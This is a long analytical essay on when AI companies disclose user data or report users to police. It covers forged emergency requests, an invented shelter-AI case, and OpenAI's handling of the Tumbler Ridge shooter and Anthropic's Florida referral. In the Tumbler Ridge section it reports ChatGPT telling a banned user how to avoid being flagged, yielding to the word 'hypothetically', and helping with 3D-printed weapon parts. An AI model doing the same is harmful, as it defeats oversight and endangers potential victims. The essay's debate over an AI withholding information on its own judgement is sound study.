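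Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* (2022) notes that the United States has about 18,000 police organisations, so a company may struggle to tell whether a request is genuine. The chat platform Discord complied with a forged request, and Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had too. Some criminals sold forged requests as a service.

The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) describes a continuing trade in forged requests, in which one criminal offered lessons for $100 and another claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries. In December 2023, criminals were sending companies requests with a warning that someone would suffer greatly or die without an immediate answer. PayPal refused a forged request that included a case number for a supposed child-trafficking investigation.

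A fraudster can claim that someone is about to die just as easily as an honest officer can. The claim is a good reason to check quickly, but it doesn't entitle the person making it to the data. The FBI advises companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, to check that the laws cited fit the sender's country, and to contact both the sender and the authority the sender claims to represent. Contacting the authority separately is essential because, if the sender's email account has been hacked, the hacker will receive any reply sent to it.

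These checks can establish that a request came from a real officer but not why he wants the information, which is a problem if he is the person the victim is hiding from.

### A woman hiding from a police officer

In an invented case, a shelter that receives VAWA money places a woman named Nora in a flat. The shelter installs an AI system that listens for break-ins, talks with her and answers calls to the shelter. Nora is hiding from her former partner, Paul, a police sergeant in the same city. The Justice Department allows shelters to store victims' information with outside companies if they take precautions, such as a contract stating that the shelter owns the information. If Nora had bought the system herself, the VAWA condition would not bind the company that sold it.

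The condition has no general exception for emergencies, so the shelter should plan for some emergencies when Nora moves in. It can ask her to sign a release that lets the AI give her address to an ambulance service if she collapses, or to a named police agency other than Paul's if someone breaks in. The release needs an end date, and she must be free to refuse it.

Paul calls, gives his real name and badge number, and claims that Nora has taken pills and will die unless officers reach her. The AI can refuse him on its own by following the shelter's rule to neither confirm nor deny to any caller that it serves anyone. The AI should take his details, alert the shelter's on-duty advocate and speak to Nora. If she answers and is well, Paul's story is probably false. If she is unconscious or asks for help, the AI can call an ambulance under her release without telling Paul anything.

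The human who handles the request should be an advocate who knows why Nora is hiding. An employee of the AI company might check Paul's badge number, find it genuine and give him the address. The advocate can tell Nora who called, as the Justice Department advises, and Nora will recognise the name. If Nora wants someone to check on her, the advocate can help her contact another police agency.

The AI must not tell Paul that nobody called Nora lives there. A refusal that every caller gets reveals nothing and misleads nobody. Similarly, the addiction-treatment regulations allow staff to give a caller a copy of the rules and explain that they restrict the disclosure of patient records. Staff may not tell him that the rules apply to the records of the person he named, because that would identify the person as a patient.

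A lie could also hurt Nora. If she went missing, an honest detective who had heard that the shelter didn't know her might stop looking in the right place. If the caller were a federal agent, a false answer could expose the people responsible to prosecution, as Brogan's "no" exposed him. State laws on lying to a city officer like Paul vary.

**A valid court order requires the shelter to disclose Nora's address.** The AI can acknowledge receipt, preserve the relevant records and send the order to the shelter's lawyer, but it should not decide whether to comply. The lawyer first confirms with the court that the order is real, because criminals forge legal papers. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported that they had used hacked police accounts to send unauthorised subpoenas.

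The judge may not know that an officer involved in the case is the man Nora fled. The lawyer can explain this and ask the judge to cancel the order or limit who sees the address. Meanwhile, the shelter has to try to notify Nora and can offer to move her. If the judge upholds the order, the shelter must obey it. If the AI claimed to have no address, or deleted it, it would deceive the judge, the one person with authority to protect Nora from misuse of the order.

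Nora tells the AI that she will shoot Paul if he comes to the flat. She may now be a danger to him, and his life matters even though he has threatened hers. But her threat is conditional, and it might express fear, a plan to defend herself if he breaks in, or a plan to kill him whatever he does. The AI can ask whether Paul is there and whether she has a gun, encourage her to move somewhere safer, and immediately connect her to a person. It should not call the police or Paul based on that statement alone.

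The advocate should talk to Nora, but she shouldn't assess the threat alone, since her job is to take Nora's side. A clinician who has experience with violent threats should join her, and the shelter's lawyer should determine whether any law requires a warning. If state law gives the clinician a duty to protect, the VAWA condition allows the disclosure required by that duty. If state law permits a warning but doesn't require one, they need Nora's consent or a court order.

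Any warning might provoke Paul or help him find Nora, so it should leave out her address and go through an agency where he doesn't work. If officers ask whether Nora has threatened anyone, the shelter can decline to answer unless the law compels it, but it can't truthfully answer "no".

### Should the AI be able to withhold by itself?

The best argument for letting the AI withhold the address without human approval is that Paul's call leaves no time to find the right person to ask. A tired employee may trust a policeman who sounds frightened for someone's life. The shelter can still release the address ten minutes later, but nobody can take it back once Paul has it.

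Waiting has a cost if the emergency is real. Let *g* be the probability that a caller's emergency is real, *d* the chance that a ten-minute delay would then cost Nora her life, and *k* the chance that she dies if a dangerous caller gets her address. Waiting is safer when

(1 − *g*)*k* > *gd*.

Suppose that nine callers in ten are honest, that a dangerous caller who got the address would kill Nora one time in five, and that delay would be fatal in 1% of real emergencies. Then disclosing at once carries a 2% risk of death, against 0.9% for waiting. Immediate disclosure becomes safer only if delay would be fatal in more than about 2.2% of real emergencies. These numbers are invented, but they show that waiting can be right even when most callers are honest. The AI can also reduce the risk of waiting by talking to Nora and calling an ambulance itself.

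The reply is that nobody is accountable for the AI's decision. A lawyer who wrongly withholds information can lose her licence, and a shelter director who defies a court can be jailed for contempt. Software can't be punished in either way. If Nora really had taken pills and died while the AI turned away an honest officer, the shelter might blame the AI company, which might blame the shelter's settings.

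This objection rules out an AI that judges for itself which officers deserve the truth. It is weaker against an AI that follows a rule the shelter's director has approved, because she can answer for that rule as she would for her instructions to a night receptionist. The AI should therefore withhold the information by default while it contacts a named person, and try a second person if the first doesn't respond. People should make any final refusal, and the AI should never hide a police request from them.

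Both sides of this argument rest on an invented case. The two incidents that Cheon and colleagues contrast concern whether companies volunteered information to police, and in neither did an AI system withhold information on its own initiative. Their study excludes responses to police requests, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI system has ever done so.

The AI's own judgement is a poor substitute for the advocate's. Suppose instead that Paul is not a policeman and is holding Nora captive in the flat. He installed the system himself and told it that she is a confused relative and that corrupt officers are hunting them both. An AI that withholds information whenever it believes police are the danger would help him hide her. The shelter's advocate has met Nora and can speak to her alone, but the AI may have only Paul's account.

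## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooter: reviewed but not reported

In the invented case, Nora's AI system withholds information from a policeman to protect her. The best-known real case of withholding involves people at OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, who decided not to tell police about a user whom an AI system had flagged as a possible danger to others. On 10 February 2026, that user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, shot her mother and her 11-year-old brother dead at home in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then drove to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and an education assistant before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI staff had reviewed her conversations and banned her account.

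### The flag, the review and the ban

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI detected the shooter's account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence.

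O'Leary did not describe the conversations. According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), Van Rootselaar had discussed committing a mass shooting at a shopping mall. The magazine relied on unnamed sources and on parts of her chat history, and OpenAI did not answer its questions.

O'Leary also left out a disagreement among OpenAI's staff, which the Wall Street Journal had reported a few days before her letter. According to The Next Web's summary of that report, *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations. Some saw an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended contacting Canadian police, but the company's leaders refused. OpenAI confirmed part of this in an email quoted in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, acknowledging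 that it had considered a referral and decided that the account fell short of its "higher threshold".

People suing OpenAI give two versions of the staff's advice. Some plaintiffs claim that two employees found a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). British Columbia, which is also suing, alleges that the whole review team recommended a referral, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. No court has tested either version. If only two of the twelve people who had read the conversations wanted to report her, the leaders may have sided with the majority, whereas if the whole team did, the leaders overruled all of them.

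### Why the conversations fell short

In June 2025, OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to police was what O'Leary called "credible and imminent planning". She did not explain how the conversations fell short of it. The criteria OpenAI later adopted, as she described them, allow for users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, which suggests that reviewers had previously looked for all three.

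On those criteria, the June conversations were a mixed case. Van Rootselaar later told ChatGPT that she had named a famous real mall as the target and herself as the attacker, but she also claimed that the scenario wasn't real. If she gave no date, a reviewer could reasonably have concluded that no attack was about to happen. That would have been correct, since she attacked eight months later in a different place.

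There is a case for a strict threshold. O'Leary pointed out that OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and has to protect the privacy of the vast majority, who use its products responsibly. Many people write violent fiction, and police can't usefully visit them all. Requiring a threat to be imminent sharply reduces referrals.

But it also excludes grave threats with a long lead time, like Poddar's. If OpenAI had weighed imminence against clarity and seriousness, as the Supreme Court of Canada does, a named target and a named attacker might have made up for the missing date. If the reviewers applied OpenAI's rule as it stood, it would be unfair to blame only them, because the rule was badly suited to threats that develop slowly.

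Because no attack was about to happen, OpenAI also had time for gentler steps. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a federal judge hearing the lawsuits described the user as someone who identified herself as a minor and spoke of mental health problems. A clinician could have read the conversations and advised on what to do. The only response O'Leary described between banning an account and going to police was directing distressed users to local helplines.

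### Who had the final say

Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, called the decision not to report "fundamentally a human error" in Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. OpenAI had human reviewers and still missed the case. If the press account is right, the reviewers who wanted to call the police had enough information to do so but lacked the authority.

Lawrence Moore was in a similar position to OpenAI's reviewers when his superior closed Poddar's case. But Moore knew his patient, while the reviewers had only text from a stranger. They had less reason to be confident than he did, which gave their leaders a stronger reason to want a second opinion.

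Companies also have good reasons not to let one employee send police to a user's home. Anxious reviewers would report many harmless people, and two users who wrote the same thing might be treated differently. But when a dozen reviewers disagree about whether someone is about to kill, their disagreement is a sign that the case needs a closer look. An escalation rule could send such cases to a clinician or threat assessor who doesn't answer to the executives responsible for the product.

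### The second account

Van Rootselaar soon returned to ChatGPT on a second account. Mother Jones reports that she told the chatbot about the ban, and that it advised her to present violence as fictional or hypothetical and to avoid real locations so that she would "never get flagged again". In August 2025, ChatGPT refused to write a scenario in which she attacked a college campus with a shotgun. It complied after she added "hypothetically", according to Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*.

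Her questions about guns concerned real weapons. A follow-up investigation, Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), describes a photo she uploaded in September of a 3D-printed magazine that held 35 rounds and had "JESS" printed on its side. ChatGPT called it "super cute". About six weeks later, when the magazine's spring was failing, ChatGPT offered to work out a better one. In December she asked which plastic to use for a rifle foregrip. ChatGPT at first refused to help build firearms, but when she tried again it recommended one.

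A reviewer might have taken her for a writer with a morbid imagination from the stories alone, or for a hobbyist from the questions about plastics alone. A reviewer who saw both and knew about the earlier ban would have had much stronger grounds for a referral than anyone had in June. If Mother Jones has described the records accurately, failing to recognise her return was a worse mistake than the original decision.

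OpenAI already had a system for finding banned users who open new accounts, but it missed her second account. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the account only after the killer's name became public, and then shared it with police. To get better at recognising the few users it has banned, a company must collect and keep more identifying information about everyone.

A ban without a referral can also make a dangerous person harder to help. The California Supreme Court saw the same drawback in the failed attempt to confine Poddar. Van Rootselaar learned that OpenAI had noticed her, and she changed how she wrote, but nobody who could have checked on her found out.

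### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary sent her letter on 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers questioned OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa. She wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and that reviewers can find a risk of imminent violence even if a user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing. Under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer to police the account it banned in June 2025.

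O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds. OpenAI has relaxed its standard of evidence for imminence, but the revised criteria still require an "imminent and credible risk". She did not say whether the outside experts can order a referral or only advise one. The Next Web points out that the changes are voluntary and that OpenAI's leaders could still overrule a recommendation.

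O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. If so, the company might have found Van Rootselaar's account before the shooting by applying the new criteria to old cases. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) reports that Solomon announced in March that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to such a review. A company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this when asked by BetaKit for its article *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. By late September, Solomon's office was saying that OpenAI had undertaken a review of past cases, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

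O'Leary promised transparency about reports to police but did not say how many OpenAI makes. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the new threshold is sensible. To weigh missed attacks against needless police visits, they would also need to know how many accounts like Van Rootselaar's OpenAI bans and how many of those accounts' owners turn violent.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, is trying to find out how OpenAI makes these decisions. On 10 April, Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols (CityNews, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). On 30 April, he said the institute was still working out what it would receive, and complained that the government did not understand "the black box of their enforcement threshold". The review was still under way in late September.

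### Whether a report would have stopped her

British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the killings. OpenAI did not make that call, so nobody can know whether it would have prevented them.

Police and health services already knew that Van Rootselaar was troubled. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that local police had gone to her home after she started a fire while on drugs. Mother Jones mentions past psychiatric hospitalisations. She had also posted about guns on Reddit and apparently made a mall-shooting simulation on Roblox, a game platform popular with children.

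Given this history, a referral might have led police to act, or it might have changed nothing. Officers who knew about the fire might have taken a report of mass-shooting fantasies more seriously than the same report about someone they didn't know. Or they might have talked to her, found nothing they could act on, and left, as the campus police did with Poddar. Earlier contact with police and hospitals had not prevented the attack.

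A report in June would also have come before much of the alleged planning. US prosecutors have charged James Bryant, who lived in Washington state, with conspiring with Van Rootselaar. Bryant has pleaded not guilty, and her trial is due in December 2027. The two exchanged nearly 74,000 texts, which Bryant's lawyers say the government has misconstrued, according to Charlebois (2026), *Roommates agree to supervise alleged B.C. mass shooting co-conspirator if released*. The exchange began on 1 August 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Lawyers Seek Release for James Bryant Tumbler Ridge Shooting Co-Conspirator*, a news aggregator's summary of court papers, so officers who visited in June could not have found these texts.

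According to the same summary, Bryant talked Van Rootselaar out of an attack planned for 6 January 2026. If that is true, the danger became imminent, receded and returned within about five weeks, and a company waiting for signs of an imminent attack would have had little time to notice them.

A June report would have prevented the attack only if police had followed it up, found grounds to intervene, and done something whose effect lasted until February. Suppose the chances of those three steps were 80%, 40% and 50%. The report would then have had a 16% chance of preventing the attack (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5) and, with eight lives at stake, would have saved 1.28 lives on average. These numbers are invented and apply only to a user who really will attack, and OpenAI could not have known that this user would. Still, the example shows that doubts about whether a report would have worked are a poor excuse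 for not making one.

### The apology and the lawsuits

Altman apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge in a letter dated 23 April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier at the time, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

The first lawsuit had already begun in March, when Cia Edmonds sued OpenAI in British Columbia on behalf of her 12-year-old daughter, Maya Gebala, who was shot three times in the head and neck and survived with a severe brain injury. Other families sued in federal court in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Teachers, students and a principal followed on 2 September, alleging that the company made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The province announced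 its own California lawsuit on 21 September. By November, OpenAI faced 41 suits in California.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. Mark Stacey, the husband of a victim, had invoked the duty to protect, and one of the company's arguments is that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. That is true, but it may not settle the matter, because *Tarasoff* based the duty on the therapist's relationship with the patient. The plaintiffs would have to persuade a court that a chatbot company has a comparable relationship with its users. If they do, and they also prove that OpenAI's reviewers recognised the danger, their case fits even Justice Mosk's narrow version of the duty, which covers only dangers that somebody actually recognised.

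The company also argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers conversations with chatbots. This is more relevant to what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar than to OpenAI not telling police about her. OpenAI adds that none of her 10,000-plus messages mentioned the school, and that she sent about three messages a day from November 2025, down from about 30. Without the school's name, police would have struggled to guard the right building, but they could still have visited her. The drop in messages is weak evidence that she was less dangerous, since she was asking about rifle parts in December.

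OpenAI wants the case tried in British Columbia, where it says many of the witnesses and records are. It argues that the case involves local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Local institutions may well share responsibility, but OpenAI itself decided not to report the shooter. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley was due to hear OpenAI's request on 17 December.

OpenAI refused to give the shooter's conversations to the province, although the RCMP says every company that received its requests complied. In September, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce records, and the company challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

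On 3 December, Corley rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the chats sealed. The company had cited the RCMP investigation, privacy in British Columbia and the Stored Communications Act. Her ruling concerns public access to court records, so it doesn't decide whether that Act would have allowed OpenAI to call the police in June 2025. She let the parties black out one name and any instructions for making explosives or other weapons, and ordered them to file the otherwise unredacted complaints by 8 December. They must still negotiate redactions to the full chat logs, which are more than 4,000 pages long. If OpenAI had made a referral in June 2025, it could have given police a few of those pages in confidence.

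## Anthropic and the Florida arrest: reviewed and reported

In September 2026, seven months after the Tumbler Ridge killings, reviewers at Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, read messages about a shooting and did contact the authorities. They reported a 30-year-old woman in Lee County, Florida, who had allegedly threatened the local sheriff's office. Deputies arrested her. She faces a felony charge and is presumed innocent.

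### Two messages and a reviewer

According to the arrest report, the woman told Claude on 26 September that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) gives the time of the message as 5:10 a.m. and quotes her as saying that she would do it right away. In another message at 1:07 the next morning, she allegedly wrote that this was "100% last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’*.

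Investigators wrote that Anthropic's software looks for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that the most severe cases go to human reviewers, according to Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026). TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026) adds that a reviewer judged the threat credible before reporting it. Deputies detained the woman at home without incident. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.

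She later said she uses Claude like a diary, according to Sheriff Carmine Marceno, whose office she had allegedly threatened. He is the only public source for this explanation, so her lawyer may give a different account.

The reviewer had more information than OpenAI's reviewers had in June 2025. The woman's messages named a target, a weapon and a time, and OpenAI's old threshold seems to have required all three. But she was still typing to Claude about twenty hours after announcing an immediate attack, which suggests the earlier message was venting. A new gun made the later message harder to dismiss. Unlike a therapist, the reviewer could not ask her what she meant.

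Anthropic also lacked the gentlest option that the *Tarasoff* majority gave therapists, which was to discreetly warn the person in danger. The people in danger here were the police, so warning them meant alerting an agency that could arrest her. A detective from the threatened office then took over the investigation.

Reporting her was reasonable given those two messages. It is unknown whether the report prevented a shooting. Nobody was shot, but she may never have meant what she wrote.

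### Three other referrals

Tom's Hardware counts the Lee County conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach police since August. An earlier case, also in Florida, involved ChatGPT.

| Date and place | Chatbot | Subject of the messages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, Florida | ChatGPT | Killing an ex-girlfriend | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| 11 August, San Antonio | Claude | Shooting at an elementary school | Arrest, felony charge |
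| 14 August, San Francisco | Claude | A threat to Anthropic's chief executive | No arrest or charge |
| 26–27 September, Lee County | Claude | Shooting up the sheriff's office | Arrest, felony charge |

The ChatGPT case is the strongest example in favor of referrals. OpenAI told the FBI about the man's messages, and deputies arrested him in May. The Daily Wire, citing the Palm Beach Post, reports that he was already harassing the woman outside the chat. She had blocked him on several platforms, and he kept texting her from disposable numbers. Once, while she was at her gym, he sent her just its name. Police could therefore check his messages to ChatGPT against her experience, and the two supported each other.

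A deputy who read the logs saw rehearsal and planning rather than emotional outbursts, but the deputy had only the man's side of the conversation. ChatGPT's replies might have shown whether he was answering its questions, continuing a story or ignoring attempts to calm him down.

San Antonio police, acting on an FBI alert, arrested a 22-year-old man. WBAP's *Man Arrested After AI Chats Detail Alleged Plan To ‘Shoot Up Kids’* (2026) puts his bail at $250,000. He too is presumed innocent.

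The San Francisco user threatened Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle. Anthropic notified police. Its staff may find it harder to judge a threat to their own leader calmly than a threat to a stranger, so an executive could reasonably ask someone outside the company to check that kind of case.

The lack of a charge in San Francisco does not prove that the report was a false alarm, because the man may have been dangerous without having broken the law. California's criminal-threats statute requires proof that the speaker intended his words to be taken as a threat and that the threatened person felt sustained fear. A message typed to a chatbot may meet neither requirement.

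### What the emergency exception allows

The Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986, generally prohibits companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents. A customer can sue over a knowing violation. The emergency exception, 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8), lets a company disclose only communications that relate to the emergency, and only if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

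An honest mistake is therefore lawful, and so is disclosing nothing. If the Act applies to Claude, Anthropic could disclose the two Lee County messages, but it would have a weaker case for disclosing months of unrelated diary entries.

Cheon and colleagues mention another exception, for messages that a provider obtains inadvertently and that appear to relate to a crime. A company that scans conversations for threats would struggle to argue that it found them inadvertently.

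Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. It protects services that let people send each other messages, but someone using Claude is writing to software. It also protects remote storage and computer processing, which seems a closer fit, but only if the provider has no authority to look at the contents for other purposes. A company whose terms let it train models on conversations may therefore not be covered.

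Users are better protected from disclosure if the Act applies. If it doesn't, the main limits are state law and the company's own promises, and Anthropic's promises are loose. Its privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property", while the Act's emergency exception does not cover harm to property. Some press accounts of the arrest quote stricter wording about imminent physical harm or death, but that wording comes from Anthropic's policy on government requests. Cheon and colleagues, who compared six companies' policies, therefore did not count it as a limit on reports that Anthropic makes on its own initiative.

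Anthropic's published figures don't show how often it makes referrals to law enforcement. According to Tom's Hardware, the company reported no emergency requests from law enforcement in the second half of 2025, but that count excludes its own referrals.

Police use the same law when they already know about a threat and need to find the person who made it. In November 2026, someone emailed threats to the sheriff of Miami-Dade County. Detectives sent Google an emergency request and received account records and internet addresses that led them to a hotel. According to CBS News' *Central Florida man accused of emailing threats to Miami-Dade Sheriff Rosie Cordero-Stutz*, state agents were at the suspect's door less than seven hours after the first email. He has pleaded not guilty.

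### Can someone threaten a diary?

The Miami-Dade suspect faces charges much like the one in Lee County, but his emails went to the sheriff's official address, while the Lee County messages went to Claude. Florida Statute 836.10 makes it a second-degree felony, with up to 15 years in prison, to send, post or transmit a written threat to kill or injure someone or to carry out a mass shooting. The threat must be made in a way that allows another person to view it.

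Prosecutors can argue that the woman's messages meet this condition because Anthropic's staff could and did read them. The statute covers text that another person *may* view, so she did not have to choose a reader.

On that reading, though, a private note saved to any online service could be a felony if an employee could open it. The argument is also circular, because Anthropic had people read the messages to prevent a shooting, and prosecutors could then cite those readers as the audience that made the messages a crime.

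She also has a defence under the constitutional protection of free speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state must show that a person accused of making threats was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see his words as threatening violence. Someone who believes that no human will ever read her words can hardly have disregarded that risk. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, infers from the diary remark that she did not know Anthropic's employees could see her chats. A jury might infer the opposite, because her later message reportedly ended by cursing an unnamed "you", which is unusual in a diary, although she may have meant Claude.

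The ChatGPT user's conviction does not settle any of this. He pleaded guilty to charges that included written threats under the same statute, so no judge had to decide whether typing to a chatbot counts. Other states phrase the offence differently, and Texas defines a terroristic threat partly by the reaction the speaker intends, such as fear or an emergency response. A man in San Antonio who expected no one to read his messages could deny intending either.

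### When a human reader replaces a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, and police normally need a warrant to read someone's private messages. The amendment does not restrict a private company acting on its own initiative. Under the private-search doctrine, if a company's employee has already looked at something and hands it over, police may look at it again without a warrant, but they may not go further than the employee did.

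The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Freight company employees had opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The agents could reopen the parcel without a warrant because they learned nothing by doing so that the employees didn't already know.

Software complicates the rule, because a program can flag a file that no person has opened. Courts have dealt with this mainly in cases about child sexual abuse images. Section 2258A of title 18 requires providers to report such images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports to police. This duty applies whether or not danger is imminent. Many reports start with a hash, a short code computed from a file. Once employees have identified an abuse image, software can detect exact copies by their matching hash.

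In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched only one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the whole email to the centre without anyone at AOL opening it, and an analyst there opened the email and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the centre as part of the government or its agent, and held that the analyst had searched further than AOL.

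*United States v. Wilson* (2021) took the same reasoning further. Google's software had matched all four images in a report to identical copies that Google employees had previously examined, but no employee had opened Wilson's files. A police officer then viewed them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that the search was unlawful and threw out Wilson's conviction. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed that a hash match alone did not allow police to view the files without a warrant, but it let prosecutors keep the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith.

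The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have sided with police. They reasoned that a hash match makes a file's contents almost certain, so an officer who opens it only confirms what the company already knew. That argument is much weaker for a chatbot's threat detector, which classifies sentences that nobody has seen before and can misclassify a crime novel as a real plan.

If Anthropic's software had sent the Lee County conversation to police unread, the woman's lawyer could have relied on *Wilson* and *Maher* to argue that officers needed a warrant to open it. That argument was much harder to make once an employee had read the two messages and passed them on. Human review protected her against software errors, but it may also have deprived her of a judge's decision on whether police could read her messages.

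The loss may be small in a real emergency, since police can often search without a warrant when they reasonably believe lives are in immediate danger. The loss matters more when the danger develops slowly or the report is wrong.

The doctrine also gives companies a reason to limit what reviewers read. A reviewer who reads a month of entries can judge far better than one who reads two lines whether someone is making a threat or just having a bad night. But if the company sends police everything she read, they can read all of it without a warrant. The sensible compromise is for reviewers to read widely but send police only the relevant entries, leaving them to seek a warrant for the rest.

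If lawmakers require AI companies to search users' conversations for threats, the companies may become agents of the government, and the searches may then need a warrant. Congress avoided this problem for child sexual abuse images in Section 2258A, which requires providers to report the images they know about but explicitly does not require them to search for any.

### The father and the medical photographs

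In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video appointment, and a doctor prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone had copied the pictures to his Google account. Two days after he took them, Google disabled the account for harmful content.

In 2022, Kashmir Hill wrote in the New York Times about a man whose pictures Google's software had flagged as apparent abuse. The pictures were new, so no hash could have matched them. A human reviewer agreed that they looked like abuse, and Google reported the man. San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and photographs. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred.

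By then the father had lost his email, his contacts, years of family photographs and his phone number, which also came from Google. The investigator had not been able to reach him because neither his phone nor his email worked. The father appealed to Google with the police's findings, but the company still refused to restore the account. Google defended its reviewers, saying they had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. It also pointed to a video in his account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman.

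Adding a second reviewer of the same kind would probably not have helped, because a reviewer could not tell from the pictures alone that the father had taken them at a nurse's request. Google had good reason not to ask him before reporting, since a real abuser might respond by destroying evidence. Once police had cleared him, that reason no longer applied, and Google could have corrected its mistake at almost no risk to any child.

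The legal duty also pushes companies towards reporting. A provider that knowingly fails to report abuse material risks a heavy fine, while one that reports an innocent parent rarely pays anything. Justice Clark expected the *Tarasoff* duty to distort therapists' judgement in the same way. Cheon and colleagues cite a study of the reporting system that documented poor-quality reports and overloaded police. Overloaded investigators have less time to discover that a picture was meant for a doctor.

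### From warning to evidence

In San Francisco, police had to decide whether a crime had occurred, and they cleared the father. The Lee County woman is in a worse position, because her messages are both the sign of danger and the alleged crime. Florida's prosecutors don't have to prove that she would have attacked, which is the risk Anthropic's reviewer had to judge. Even if she shows that she never meant to go near the sheriff's office, they can argue that she wrote a threat another person could view.

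A trial will not test whether the reviewer was right about the danger. The review had some value because it kept police from acting on a software flag alone. But it gave the woman no chance to explain herself before deputies came to her home, and it did not limit how they used her words afterwards.

The prospect of punishment should affect the decision to report, because it makes a false alarm worse. If a missed attack is 200 times as bad as a needless police visit, the threshold derived in the opening section is about 0.5%. If a report usually brings a felony charge as well, and that makes a false alarm ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 5%. A conscientious reviewer would then not report some dangerous people she would otherwise have reported.

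Cheon and colleagues propose a separate court review before a user can be punished for a referred conversation itself. The court could examine whether the referral was justified and whether the user did anything beyond writing, such as preparing an attack. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as ordinary evidence of other crimes. Under such a rule, the ChatGPT user in Florida could still have faced prosecution for stalking his ex-girlfriend.

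The main objection is that a criminal charge can protect people too. It lets a court jail a dangerous person before trial or set conditions for release, and probation allows years of supervision. But Florida police can instead ask a civil court for a risk protection order, which takes away a person's guns for up to a year without a conviction. If that were the usual result of a report about someone who had only written to a chatbot, Anthropic's reviewers could reasonably report on weaker evidence than they should require now.

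## Suicide risk: when the person in danger is the person monitored

Anthropic's reviewer in the Lee County case overrode a woman's privacy to protect other people, but when someone tells a chatbot that he wants to die, a police referral would override his privacy for his own protection. OpenAI reports some threats against others to police, but said in August 2025 that it was not reporting suicidal users. It has since built ways to alert parents and friends instead.

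### Why suicide is different

Consent is a real option when the danger is suicide. Someone who has been suicidal before may well agree, while he is not in crisis, to let a company contact his sister if it happens again, whereas someone planning an attack will hardly agree to let a company warn the victim.

The police also have less of a role. Cheon and colleagues, citing a global legal review, note that suicide and self-harm are not crimes in most jurisdictions, so officers who visit a suicidal person usually have no offence to investigate. They come because they can reach the person at any hour and may have the power to take them to hospital.

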